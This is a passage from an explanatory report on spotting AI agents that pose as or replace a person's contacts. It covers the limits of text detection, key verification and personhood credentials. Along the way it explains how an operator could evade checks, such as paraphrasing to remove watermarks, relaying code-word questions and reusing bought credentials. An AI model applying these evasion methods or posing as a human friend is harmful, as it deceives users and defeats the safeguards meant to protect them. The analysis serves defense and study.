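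An operator who adds new accounts has to hide them among the real ones. Alvisi and colleagues calculated how many attack edges this takes. They assumed, as in their Facebook test, that there are as many fakes as real accounts and that the fakes can copy the real network's links. Attack edges are placed at random, but popular accounts are more likely to receive one. In the table, m is the number of links between real accounts and φ is the network's conductance, which is low if some group is nearly cut off from the rest. The last column applies the results to the New Orleans Facebook network.

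| Property of the network | Attack edges that hide the fakes | Enough on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links per account | 0 or more | 0 |
| Diameter | 1 or more | 1 |
| Clustering coefficient | Any number from 0 to m | 0 |
| Conductance | From φ × m × log(1/φ) to m | About 64,000 |

The first three properties are almost useless for detection. A copy of the network has the same mix of popular and unpopular accounts even if no link joins it to the original. A single link between the two keeps the diameter to about double the original's. The clustering coefficient falls a little, but it varies so much between real networks that a small drop wouldn't stand out. The coefficient is 0.09 for chats on Yahoo! Messenger and 0.79 for actors who have worked together.

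Conductance makes the operator's task much harder. The figure of 64,000 is rough because the theorem ignores constant factors, but simple arithmetic gives a firm minimum of about 33,000 attack edges. With fewer, the fake half's conductance would be below 0.020, the estimated value for the real network, so the fake half would be more cut off than any group of real users.

Even 64,000 attack edges is only about one for each of the 63,392 fakes. In *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues simulated 20 attacks of each strength on nine networks. When there were about a tenth as many attack edges as real links, the average conductance ended at or above its original value in eight of the nine networks. Hiding from this measure therefore takes many attack edges, but an operator could get enough of them if each fake won over one or two strangers.

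These numbers don't apply directly to a person with 80 false contacts, because they were calculated for attack edges spread over the whole network. When one person's contacts are replaced, all the attack edges end at that person's account, so the fake accounts are much more isolated from the rest of the network.

### How similar can human and AI text become?

A text detector looks for differences between what people write and what models write. If the two became identical, it would have nothing to find. Mathematicians measure the remaining difference by the total variation distance, or TV. Suppose the user asks "Are you coming tonight?", and a friend and an agent imitating that friend would choose between three replies as follows:

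| Reply | Friend | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 50% | 40% |
| "yep" | 30% | 30% |
| "sure" | 20% | 30% |

The TV is half the sum of the differences, with their signs ignored. Here it is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2, or 0.1. The TV is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text.

The best possible detector uses both columns and picks whichever source is more likely to have sent the reply. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that if friend and agent are equally likely beforehand, this detector is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. In the example, that is 45%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A detector could be right every time only if the TV were 1, meaning that each reply could have come from only one of the two sources, but almost any chat message could have come from both.

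Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a similar limit on a detector's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, the share of AI texts a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most the TV, and that share can't exceed 100%. The formula is the area under the line that plots the highest possible catch rate against the false positive rate. If the TV is 0.1, the AUC can be at most 0.595. The best detector in the three-reply example reaches about 0.565.

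A useful detector needs a much larger difference. An AUC of 0.9 requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89. The limit holds for any two sources, including a person and a model trained to imitate them.

The formula doesn't show that the TV is small in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, but their evidence is thin. They trained small networks on artificial sequences of three symbols, for which they could calculate the TV exactly. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, after sorting words and word fragments into five groups. In both experiments, larger models came closer to the original data. But using only five groups hides most of the differences between two writers, so the second experiment can't show how close GPT-2 came.

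Dawkins and colleagues' tests suggest that tweets from fine-tuned models still differ detectably from human tweets. A detector trained on a model's own tweets reached 71.6% accuracy on an even mix of human and AI tweets, which is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two is at least 0.43. GPTZero did no better than chance, so it probably missed evidence.

A company that supplies a model can also deliberately increase the total variation distance (TV) between its text and human text by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Sadasivan and colleagues tried to remove a watermark by having another model reword passages of about 300 tokens (words or word fragments) several times. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.3% of the passages before rewording and 9.7% after. Five rounds of rewording took about 36 seconds per passage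 and usually made the text only slightly worse. An operator could do the same to every message for very little money.

### Do more messages solve the problem?

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator often has many texts from the same account. If these texts are independent, and single human and AI texts differ even slightly, the total variation distance (TV) between whole collections rises towards 1 as the number of texts grows.

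In the three-reply example, the best detector's AUC would rise from 0.565 with one reply to about 0.96 with 100 independent replies and 0.99 with 200. The number of texts required grows with 1/TV², so if the TV were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the detector would need about 100 times as many. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source.

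But messages in one conversation aren't independent. If two friends spend a week discussing a broken boiler, 50 messages about it give a detector less evidence than 50 messages on different subjects. Chakraborty and colleagues cover this case with a second theorem, which assumes that sentences depend on each other within a topic but not across topics. Detection remains possible but takes more sentences.

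A contact's personal style is harder to deal with because it affects their messages on every topic. If one person in ten writes exactly as the agents do, a detector that catches all the agents will also flag those people, however many messages it reads.

Schnell also stresses that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language write differently, and so do models given different instructions. A detector that separates one group of people from one model very well may fail on an untested pairing of group and model.

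Mixed authorship also raises the number of messages a detector needs. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) considers AI texts in which some sentences are indistinguishable from human ones, and proves that the number of sentences needed for detection rises with the share of such sentences. The same reasoning applies when a friend writes some of the messages and an agent writes the rest. If the friend writes a random half, the TV per message halves, so a detector needs roughly four times as many messages.

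Asking questions can help more than collecting text. Schnell points out that an essay detector has to work with whatever the writer handed in, whereas a questioner can choose each question based on the last answer. This freedom never makes the best possible test worse and may make it much better. But the limit still applies to the resulting conversation, so no series of questions could expose an agent that would answer every possible question with the same probabilities as the friend. No agent is yet known to have come that close to a real person.

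### What if every channel runs through the operator?

An operator who can read, block and alter everything the user sends and receives may not need such a good imitation. *Secure Computation Without Authentication* (Barak, Canetti and colleagues, 2005) studies what people can still achieve over a network controlled in this way. It begins with an attack that nobody can prevent, in which the operator cuts two people off from each other and talks to each in the other's name. Neither person can tell this apart from an ordinary conversation between the two of them.

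The operator can also relay messages between the user and the real friend. If the user asks what the two of them quarrelled about on holiday, the operator can ask the friend the same question in the user's name and return the answer. The user would take this as proof that they were talking to the friend, but an agent could write the next message. The friend might wonder why the question came up, but any message about that would go through the operator too.

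Barak and colleagues show that cryptography can still let participants make sure the same party stays at the other end of a session, though they can't learn who that party is. In their protocol, the participants first send each other keys for checking digital signatures. Each then signs the full list of keys received, so that everyone can compare lists. If the real friend took part in this exchange, an agent can't take over later without the friend's secret key. But if an agent took part instead, the signatures show only that the same agent is still there.

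Maurer and Schmid concluded more generally in *A Calculus for Secure Channel Establishment in Open Networks* (1994) that cryptography can only transfer security from one channel to another, not create it. Before two people can communicate securely over an insecure network, each must at some point have had a channel that nobody else could access at their end. A trusted courier, a passport check, or a phone call on which the two recognise each other's voices could provide one, though convincing synthetic voices have since made the phone call less reliable.

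Maurer and Schmid prove that such channels are sufficient. Their proof that the channels are also necessary assumes that no cryptographic method can create exclusive access or move it from one user to another. They state this as an axiom because they think it can't be proved, but it is hard to see how it could be false. If everything a user learns about a friend comes through the operator, the operator can in principle supply whatever the friend would have sent. The user therefore needs an anchor, which is evidence that either arrives outside the operator's channels or dates from before the operator controlled those channels.

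Such complete control would be very hard to maintain. The operator would have to cover email, phone calls and every app, and it would lose control as soon as the user visited a friend. Someone who never meets any of their contacts in person is much easier to isolate from real people.

The person with 100 contacts is in a better position because 20 of them are real, but doesn't know which 20. If the person asks everyone whether a particular contact is genuine, the 80 agents can outvote the real friends. One friend whose identity the person has confirmed face to face is more useful than all those votes, because that friend can vouch for people that friend has met in person.

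### What counts as an agent when a friend approves the drafts?

An anchor can show that an account belongs to a friend, but not how the friend's messages are produced. The table uses this report's definition of an AI agent as something that acts without a person approving each message.

| How the message comes about | Who chose the words? | Did the friend approve it? | Is an agent writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
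| The friend types it and a model corrects the spelling | Mostly the friend | Yes | No |
| A model drafts it and the friend reads and sends it | The model | Yes | No |
| A model drafts it and the friend presses send without reading | The model | Only by pressing a button | Unclear |
| A model writes and sends it | The model | No | Yes |

The cases in the last three rows can produce exactly the same message. If the friend approves every draft unchanged, the approval leaves no trace in the text, so no text detector can detect it. If the friend instead rejects one draft in ten and has the model try again, the messages sent differ from the model's unchecked output by a TV of at most 0.1, so the AUC for a single message is again at most 0.595. Timing might reveal more, unless software delays the replies.

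If all 80 of a person's friends read and approve their AI-written drafts before sending them, the person has no AI agents among their contacts. If the friends then switch on automatic sending, all 80 contacts count as agents, although the messages may not change. Someone who cared only about who chose the words would count 80 in both cases.

Schnell describes the same difficulty with essays. "AI-written" could mean that a model supplied some of the words, most of the words, the first draft or the main argument. People who build training collections label texts by one of these definitions, often without stating which, and a detector learns to reproduce those labels. It can do so extremely accurately and still not measure what its user wants to know. Schnell also warns against moving from "this text resembles a model's" to "this person used a model" and then to "this person broke the rules",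 because each step needs further evidence.

Between friends, the rules for using a model are often unclear. Someone who writes to a friend about a frightening diagnosis may not mind if a model polishes the reply, but will probably mind if the friend never read the message. Sending a model's draft doesn't show that the friend read the message. The person could find out by bringing up the diagnosis the next time they meet, but even a friend who read the message may have let a model write the reply.

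## How could a contact prove to be a real person?

A friend can prove that an account is theirs by meeting the user, giving a code word or comparing encryption keys. Someone the user has never met has no shared history to draw on, and can prove online at most that some real person is behind the account. A few companies and governments have begun to issue credentials for this. None of these methods shows who wrote a particular message.

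### Meetings and code words

Meeting face to face is the strongest check, because software can't attend in person. The user still has to link the person they meet to the account. The simplest way is to ask the friend to open the conversation on their own phone and send a message from it. This exposes a cloned account, because the real friend won't have the conversation on their phone.

Meeting an invented contact in person is less conclusive. An operator who hires people to appear on video calls could also hire someone for an afternoon and give them a phone and a summary of the chat. The user could test for a stand-in by bringing up small details from months of messages that a summary would leave out. Finding 80 stand-ins who live where the contacts claim to live would also cost far more than running 80 agents.

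A user and a friend can agree on a code word in person and never type it in a chat. When a later message seems odd, the user asks for the word. A code word is safer than a question about the past because a thief who has searched ten years of the friend's messages won't find it.

But an operator who controls the channel can relay this request to the real friend, so the right word shows only that the friend was reachable at that moment. The word also stops being secret once the friend has sent it. A list of ten single-use words solves the secrecy problem but doesn't prevent relaying. A friend who lets an agent write their messages can also tell it the words.

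### Comparing encryption keys

Comparing encryption keys can reveal that someone is intercepting messages between two friends. When a person joins an app such as Signal, the app creates a pair of keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the public key goes into the company's directory, where other people's phones fetch it to encrypt messages. An operator who tampered with the directory could replace the friend's key with their own, then read every message and change it before passing it on.

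Signal gives each pair of users a safety number that depends on the keys of both. Signal's *What is a safety number?* explains how to compare it. Suppose the user meets a friend called Alice:

1. Both open their chat with each other, tap the name at the top and choose "View Safety Number".
2. One of them scans the code on the other's screen, or they read the digits aloud.
3. If the numbers match, nobody is between them. If an operator were, each phone would hold the operator's key in place of the friend's, and the numbers would differ.
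4. The user marks Alice as verified, which changes the setting only on the user's phone.
5. If the safety number changes later, Signal shows an alert and sends no new message until the user approves the change.

Signal warns that comparing safety numbers doesn't verify anyone's identity, but also tells users that matching numbers mean they are communicating with the right person. Both statements hold if the two people meet, because the user can see who is holding the other phone. On a call, a synthetic voice could read out the matching digits.

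The alert is useful against a thief who registers Alice's phone number on another phone, because that phone has new keys. But the most common causes are innocent, such as getting a new phone or reinstalling the app, so the thief can claim one of them. The user should compare numbers again before believing that explanation.

According to *Advancing iMessage security*, Apple reduces these innocent alerts by giving each account a key that signs the keys of all its devices. Two people compare a short code once and don't need to repeat the check when one of them buys a new phone. If the account key changes, for example because Alice's phone number has moved to another account, the user sees an error in the conversation.

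Neither system would detect an agent that Alice has given access to her messages, because the agent sends messages from her own device with her own keys. The ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages would presumably pass Apple's check for this reason.

### Checking keys automatically

TechFinitive's *Signal adds automatic key verification to help prevent Person-in-the-Middle attacks* quotes Adam Boynton of the software company Jamf, who thinks "hardly anyone" ever used Signal's safety numbers. Signal introduced an automatic check in August 2026, and Yen (2026) explains how it works in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*.

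Signal records every change to its directory in a log that can only grow. Alice's app regularly looks up her own entry and would find a key she hadn't created. The user's app looks up Alice's entry when the user asks. Even in a log with a billion entries, a search examines at most 30.

A dishonest company could still show Alice one log and the user another. To prevent this, two outside auditors, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits, check each addition and sign only one version of it. Trail of Bits is unpaid (Trail of Bits, 2026). Apple and WhatsApp have similar logs. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, presents its log as a complement to scanning codes by hand (Meta, 2023). The log suits large groups, and only one person needs to run the check.

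A log proves less than a comparison in person. It shows that everyone receives the same key for a given phone number, but an agent with its own number would still pass. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns that someone can still pretend to be another person and that the check doesn't prevent account takeovers. The check also works only if the app has the contact's phone number, which excludes many people the user knows only by username.

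### How personhood credentials work

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, designed not to reveal the holder's identity. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) bases the idea on the fact that AI systems can't appear in person or break modern cryptography.

An issuer, which may be a government, a company or a charity, gives each person at most one credential. It can check for repeat applicants in three main ways. It can rely on documents such as passports and record the numbers already used. It can compare fingerprints, irises or other physical features. Or it can ask existing members to vouch for new ones.

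The credential then has to work without revealing its holder. Adler and colleagues outline one method, which would work roughly like this for Alice:

1. Alice's phone creates a secret number and a matching public key. The issuer checks that she is a person without a credential and adds the public key to a list.
2. When she joins a dating app, her phone calculates a code, called a nullifier, from the secret number and the app's name. The same two inputs always give the same code, but the app can't work back from the code to the secret.
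3. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the app that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that Alice knows the secret behind one of the keys on the list and used it to calculate the code.
4. The app stores the code. If Alice tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same code and the app can refuse.

A messaging service would receive a different code from Alice's phone. The messaging service and the dating app couldn't tell that they share a customer, even if they pooled their records with the issuer's. Adler and colleagues call this unlinkable pseudonymity. They also want credentials to expire or require regular checks, so that a stolen one doesn't work forever.

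If a platform allowed one account per credential, an operator running 80 false contacts on it would need credentials from 80 people. But Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, and a person could get a credential from each. If the platform accepted three issuers, 27 people would be enough. If the operator spread the contacts evenly over four such platforms, seven people could verify all 80. The platforms wouldn't notice, because the codes that protect ordinary users from tracking would also prevent the platforms from linking the accounts to the same seven people.

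The user could close this gap by taking the platform's place in the calculation. Each contact would compute a code from the user's name, so two contacts who relied on the same credential would send the same code, whichever app they wrote from. A user who checked the proof also wouldn't have to trust a platform's badge, which the company behind the fake dating apps could have put on every profile. Adler and colleagues have online services in mind, though, and no app seems to offer this kind of check to individuals.

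Credentials would limit large operations more than small ones. An operator would need tens of thousands of credentials to surround 1,000 people on one platform without reusing accounts, and counting links would reveal any reuse. A rule of one credential per person would come close to supplying the certified identities that Singh, Castro and colleagues had to assume.

### World ID and identity wallets in late 2026

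The largest system of this kind is World ID, which began as Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. New members look into a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs their face and irises. World reported 6 million sign-ups by July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues, and about 17.9 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In a press release on Business Wire, World reports more than 450 million uses.

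A person can get a World ID without visiting an Orb. Biometric Update describes three levels of assurance, with a selfie check the lowest, an official document in the middle, and the Orb the highest. World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but "proof of human" still requires an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). The level matters because, as Adler and colleagues warn, AI can already fake selfies well enough to fool some identity checks.

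Tinder users who have visited an Orb can display a badge on their profile. Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* reports that the option spread from a pilot in Japan to the United States and other markets in April 2026. The badge is voluntary, so a profile without it may well belong to a real person.

Zoom uses World ID to check who is on a video call. According to Zoom (2026), the system compares the photograph taken by World ID's Orb with a new selfie and a frame from the call, and displays a badge if all three match. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the feature became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October. One check keeps the badge on an account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. Someone who passed the check in the morning could presumably let a deepfake use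 the account in the afternoon. A host can guard against this by requesting a new check during the call.

The European Union is building on official identity instead. A 2024 regulation gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer digital identity wallets, apps that hold official documents and can prove single facts from them, such as the holder's age. A wallet could be the basis for a personhood credential if it let people prove they exist without giving their name. Adler and colleagues count the wallets among the projects that share their aims, but warn that details such as a digital document's period of validity may help others link a person's activities.

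A wallet that reveals a contact's legal name would be more useful against impersonation than a personhood credential. The credential shows that a real person is behind a cousin's account, but that person could be a thief. Proof of the cousin's legal name would narrow the possibilities to people with that name.

World ID is still too rare to help most people judge their friends. Axios reports roughly 1.1 million users in North America, or at most about one person in 350. At that rate, 94% of people with 20 real contacts would have none who could show a World ID.

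### Vouching systems and pseudonym parties

Some systems use people's relationships as evidence that they are real. BrightID, for example, asks people to connect with others they know and analyses the resulting graph. Its developers have used a variant of SybilRank that examines the ties between groups, so BrightID also depends on fake accounts having few links to real members.

Koll, Fu and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Sybil Defenses based on Online Social Networks*, tested how few links a fake needs to rank well under SybilRank. With two randomly placed links to real people, a fake ranked above 30% of the honest accounts. If the fake was closer to a trusted seed, one link was enough, and excluding every fake would have meant excluding 85% of the honest accounts too. Koll and colleagues did not test BrightID. They recommend adding information about each link to help distinguish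 real friendships from accepted friend requests. One example would be a record that two people had met in person.

Vouching is particularly weak when AI agents have replaced one person's contacts. The 80 agents' only link to real people is the user, who believes the agents are friends and may well vouch for all of them. A system that accepted those vouches would certify the agents as real people. Requiring members to vouch only for people they have met in person would prevent this, if members obeyed the rule.

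Adler and colleagues add that vouching is better at showing that someone exists than that they have only one credential. A person could join once through colleagues and again through a sports club under a different name. Combining vouches with fingerprints or another physical check would catch some of these duplicates, but many people choose vouching to avoid such checks.

A pseudonym party enforces the limit without a graph. People gather in person, and each receives one token. If every party takes place at the same time, nobody can attend two and collect a second token. Organisers could still invent attendees, and real attendees could sell their tokens. Adler and colleagues mention such parties as a way to choose the first trusted members of a vouching system.

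Idena moved a similar idea online by having all its members solve puzzles at the same time. The method resembles Douceur's simultaneous tests. It requires puzzles that programs can't solve, and these are becoming harder to find. Idena had several thousand members in 2022, according to Adler and colleagues. Another system, Proof of Humanity, had about 17,000.

The table shows what an operator, or the friend's own agent in the last column, would need to pass each check.

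| Check | Invented contact | Impersonated contact | Delegated contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting in person | A stand-in | A convincing double | Nothing, because the friend is real |
| Code word | Nothing, because no word exists | The word, or a way to relay the question | The word, from the friend |
| Comparing keys in person | A stand-in with the account's phone | The friend's own device | Nothing |
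| Key transparency log | A phone number | A new number, or control of the friend's | Nothing |
| Personhood credential | Someone's credential | Someone's credential | The friend's credential |
| Vouching | People willing to vouch | People who don't know the real friend | Nothing |

### Lending, selling and delegating a credential

A credential shows that a person took part when an account was verified, but that person can then hand the account to an agent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can verify many accounts. They compare these with workers who already solve picture puzzles for bots at a fraction of a cent per puzzle. A puzzle solver can serve thousands of bots, but a credential holder can verify only as many accounts as the platform allows. A low limit therefore makes each false contact more expensive.

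The extra cost may not stop someone who targets a single victim. At a hypothetical price of $50 per credential, an operator would pay $4,000 for 80 credentials. That could make it unprofitable to surround ordinary people with fake contacts, but it would hardly matter to a scammer after a rich person's savings.

Poor people are the most likely to sell their credentials. DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots* promotes a story about hustlers who exploited homeless people to game World's scanning stations. The hustlers may have wanted the cryptocurrency that World gives to new members, but someone who wanted credentials could recruit people in the same way.

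Short expiry dates and repeated face checks make a credential harder to sell, because the seller has to keep coming back, but they don't stop an honest friend from letting an agent write for them. Adler and colleagues point out that a dating app might forbid verified members from using agents this way, yet struggle to detect it after sign-up. They suggest looking for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours, but that sign would be missing if the agent ran only during its owner's usual hours.

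### Credentials for agents

Adler and colleagues also propose giving agents credentials that prove a real person is responsible for each agent, without naming that person. If an agent caused harm and its owner did nothing, the platform could suspend the owner's right to verify agents. The platform could also tell when several agents belonged to one person, which would expose an operator who ran many contacts and disclosed that they were agents.

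Someone who wants to sue over an agent's actions has to know who is responsible for the agent, and a personhood credential is designed to hide that. Adler and colleagues therefore expect that some agents will need a fuller certificate that identifies the responsible person. Between friends, the certificate might read "agent writing for Alice".

World's AgentKit lets verified people delegate their credentials to AI agents, according to DL News. The identity company Okta and the web-hosting company Vercel are working with World on ways to verify that a person approved certain actions by an AI system, Axios reports. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes similar checks for banks.

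A messaging app could in theory require a friend to approve every message with a face check, but this would prove only that the friend pressed a button. Few people would put up with it.

Adler and colleagues cite an argument from economics that suggests why an owner might label an agent. If trustworthy people can easily prove that they are trustworthy, anyone who offers no proof begins to look suspicious. This requires that nearly everyone can get the credential. As long as few people have one, an unlabelled account could belong to an agent or to an ordinary person who has never heard of the scheme. Leshchikova and colleagues also found that many people want to use an agent without dealing with other people's agents, which gives them a reason not to label their own.

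### Objections to personhood credentials

Privacy is the most common worry. World says that the proofs reveal no personal data and that the iris images stay encrypted on the user's phone. According to The Next Web (2026), critics reply that collecting the images creates a risk that cryptography applied afterwards doesn't fully remove. They also say that World has recruited disproportionately in poorer communities. Adler and colleagues note that it is hard to verify that a company's scanning hardware has no back door, and that publishing the designs helps but doesn't prove there isn't one.

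Several authorities have objected to how World obtained its scans. Torpey lists three orders:

- In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told the project to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency.
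- In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy commission ordered it to stop, also because payment had influenced consent.

These rulings concern one company's methods, not personhood credentials in general. An issuer that relied on passports would not need iris scans or cryptocurrency.

A credential that depends on official documents would exclude people who have none. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people lack official identification, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues answer that issuers can use different methods, so someone without a passport could qualify another way, and that platforms can keep basic services open to everyone. They also think credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who lack a digital identity. Still, a user who treated every contact without a credential as an agent would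 wrongly dismiss many people who lack documents.

Issuers could also gain too much power. A hostile government might deny credentials to dissidents, whose posts others would then dismiss as the work of bots. An issuer could create false credentials for its own use, and neither the one-per-person rule nor the cryptography would prevent that. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and several competing issuers. They accept that competition lets one person hold several credentials, as in the example of 27 people with three each, but consider a small, fixed number per person a reasonable compromise.

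The lead authors, Adler and Hitzig, worked at OpenAI when the paper appeared. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because Altman, who heads it, also co-founded World. The paper states that it endorses no particular system, and its many other authors come from universities, companies and non-profit groups.

### How many confirmed contacts would break the isolation?

To break the isolation, the surrounded user has to find and confirm at least one of the 20 real friends in person. If the user picked contacts at random, the chance of including at least one real person would be 68% with five contacts, 90% with ten, and 96% with 13.

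Real friends may be busy or live abroad. If only half of the 20 real friends would agree to meet, the user would need to ask 25 contacts to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one. The user should need fewer attempts if they start with relatives, neighbours and colleagues they have met before.

Refusals are informative too. Suppose half of all real contacts would agree to meet and the user asks ten. In an all-human circle, about five would accept, and the chance that at most one would accept is only about 1%. In the surrounded circle, that chance is 74%. The comparison works only if the user can realistically estimate how many friends would normally say yes, and someone whose friends are spread over three continents should expect many refusals.

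The confirmed friend can compare phones with the user. If the two phones show different messages in the same conversation, someone is altering the messages. The friend can also look up the user's other contacts from a separate account and say which ones they have met. If the 20 real contacts all belong to one group of friends, one confirmed member could identify the other 19. If they belong to four separate groups, such as family, work, school and a football club, the user needs one confirmed person from each.

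The remaining contacts, whom nobody has met, would then include both the 80 agents and genuine online friends, so the user should treat them as a list to check.

A confirmed friend is also a better starting point for the graph methods than the user's own account. A random walk from a friend with 100 links reaches the fakes within two steps only 0.8% of the time, because it has to pass through the user. Personalised PageRank would therefore rank the fakes much lower if it started from the friend.

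If credentials became common, they could help sort the remaining contacts into real people and agents. Suppose 60% of real people could show a credential and an operator had bought credentials for 5% of the agents. In the surrounded circle of 20 real people and 80 agents, 12 real people and four agents would show a credential, and 84 contacts would not. In a circle of 100 real people, only 40 would lack one. The user would learn more from the number of missing credentials than from any single credential, since a quarter of those shown in the surrounded circle would belong to agents.

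If the 80 are real friends who let agents write for them, all of them could pass these checks. They might even come to a meeting if their agents passed on the invitation. The user would then have to ask each of them in person who had been writing the messages.

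## Who could run such a detector, and what does the law require?

A user can meet a friend or agree on a code word without outside help, but most of the statistical tests need data or software that ordinary users don't have. The platform, a program on the user's phone, or an outside researcher could run these tests. The table shows what each could do.

| Test | Platform | Program on the user's phone | Outside researcher |
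|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accounts by their friendships | Yes | No | Only where friend lists are public |
| Judging how a contact writes | Only if it can read the messages | Yes | Only in chats that users donate |
| Checking reply times and active hours | Yes, across all of a contact's chats | Only in chats with this user | Only in chats that users donate |
| Comparing accounts that write to different people | Yes, but without the text if it is encrypted | No | Mostly in public posts |
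| Comparing all of one person's contacts | Only those on the platform | Yes, across several apps | Only if the person donates all the chats |

### The platform

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, so a messaging company can't test the text on its own computers. The company can still see which accounts are connected and when they are active. It could use this information to look for accounts that are active around the clock, or for groups of accounts that act at the same moments.

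Losing access to the text matters most against an operator careful enough to reword messages, because comparing the meaning of posts worked best against the reworded campaigns that Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested. A user who reports a suspicious contact could hand over that conversation, but a user who suspects nothing won't report anyone.

A platform may also not want to find the agents, as the fake dating apps showed. Meta, which owns Instagram and WhatsApp, has its own chatbot, and Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* mentions internal documents that reportedly showed the chatbot having "romantic" chats with children. A chatbot isn't a false contact if users know what it is, but a company that profits when people talk to AI has less reason to warn them about it.

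### A program on the user's phone

The phone has to decrypt messages to display them, so a program running on it could analyse text that the platform can't read. If the apps allowed it, the program could combine chats from several services, compare a friend's new messages with old ones and count how many of the user's contacts look suspicious.

A detector on a user's phone would have data on only that user's contacts. If an operator sends 1,000 people different versions of the same story, each phone holds only one version. Phones could in principle exchange summaries of how contacts write and check them for matches, but this would share information about the user's friends with someone else.

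The user's friends and family haven't agreed to have their messages analyzed. A sister who wrote about her divorce, for example, did not expect software to score her sentences. Keeping the analysis on the phone makes it less intrusive. If data must leave the phone, the program can remove the text first, as the Dona tool does, but then nobody can judge a contact's writing style.

A program that reads every conversation is also worth attacking, because an operator who took control of it would gain the archives needed to imitate the user's friends and could turn off the warnings.

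### Researchers and regulators

Researchers can collect public pages, ask users to donate their chats or make an agreement with a platform. An agreement gives them the most data, but the company sets the terms. Under Tuenti's terms, the number of fake accounts SybilRank missed was confidential. Donated chats are better suited to one person's case because they contain that person's conversations. The researcher would also need chats from many ordinary users to know what a normal social circle looks like.

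Regulators can require companies to hand over data that researchers have to request. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems that form part of a very large online platform. With some exceptions, the Office also supervises systems whose maker developed the underlying model. It can order a company to explain a system, give access to it and preserve data, and it can inspect the company's premises.

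If a very large platform secretly ran AI accounts among its members, the Office might therefore discover them from the company's records without using a detector. A national authority would be responsible for a small dating app built on another company's model, like those that ran on Claude. These powers are much less useful against a stranger who runs agents on someone else's platform, because the regulator first has to find the stranger.

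### What platforms do now

On 31 August 2026, Instagram renamed its optional "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and announced limits on profiles that show an AI-generated person without it. PYMNTS's *Instagram Looks to Limit AI-Created Accounts Posing as Human* quotes the company as saying that people "want to know when a profile features an AI-generated person". If Instagram detects an unlabelled profile, it stops recommending the posts to people who don't follow the account, according to TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* (2026). The owner can then add the label or, as Android Central's *Is it AI?* reports, appeal if Instagram has made a mistake.

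This does little about private contacts, because an agent that is already someone's friend doesn't need Instagram to recommend it to strangers. The label also depends on whether the person shown is real. Notebookcheck says the label covers the person who appears across an account's posts, comments and messages, so an agent that uses a real woman's stolen photographs may fall outside it. An agent that writes from a friend's own account would also fall outside it.

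Some undisclosed personas approach people privately. Net Influencer reports on a WIRED investigation of more than two dozen male influencers, apparently AI-generated, who promoted a dating app called Goose. Some reportedly sent direct messages to win sign-ups. Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* describes half a dozen synthetic women with a combined following of about a million on Instagram. Most of their accounts did not disclose that they were AI-generated.

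Other companies have also focused on public posts. Gamble, in *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*, notes that Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed and that LinkedIn lets users report posts that look like "AI slop". In May 2026, the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, said Meta must do more about deceptive AI content, including content from networks of inauthentic accounts.

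A platform's count of the fake accounts it has removed is a poor guide to how many remain. A company that removes a million fakes may have caught nearly all of them or only one in ten. The count can rise because detection has improved, because attacks have increased, or because one operator reopens the same accounts every week. It may also combine accounts run by simple spam scripts, human scammers and AI agents. It leaves out delegated contacts because their accounts are genuine.

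Planting test accounts gives a better measure. Boshmaf and colleagues created all of their bots themselves, so they knew what share Facebook had missed. A platform could let outsiders repeat such tests and publish the share it caught and the number of bans it reversed on appeal.

### The EU's duty to disclose AI

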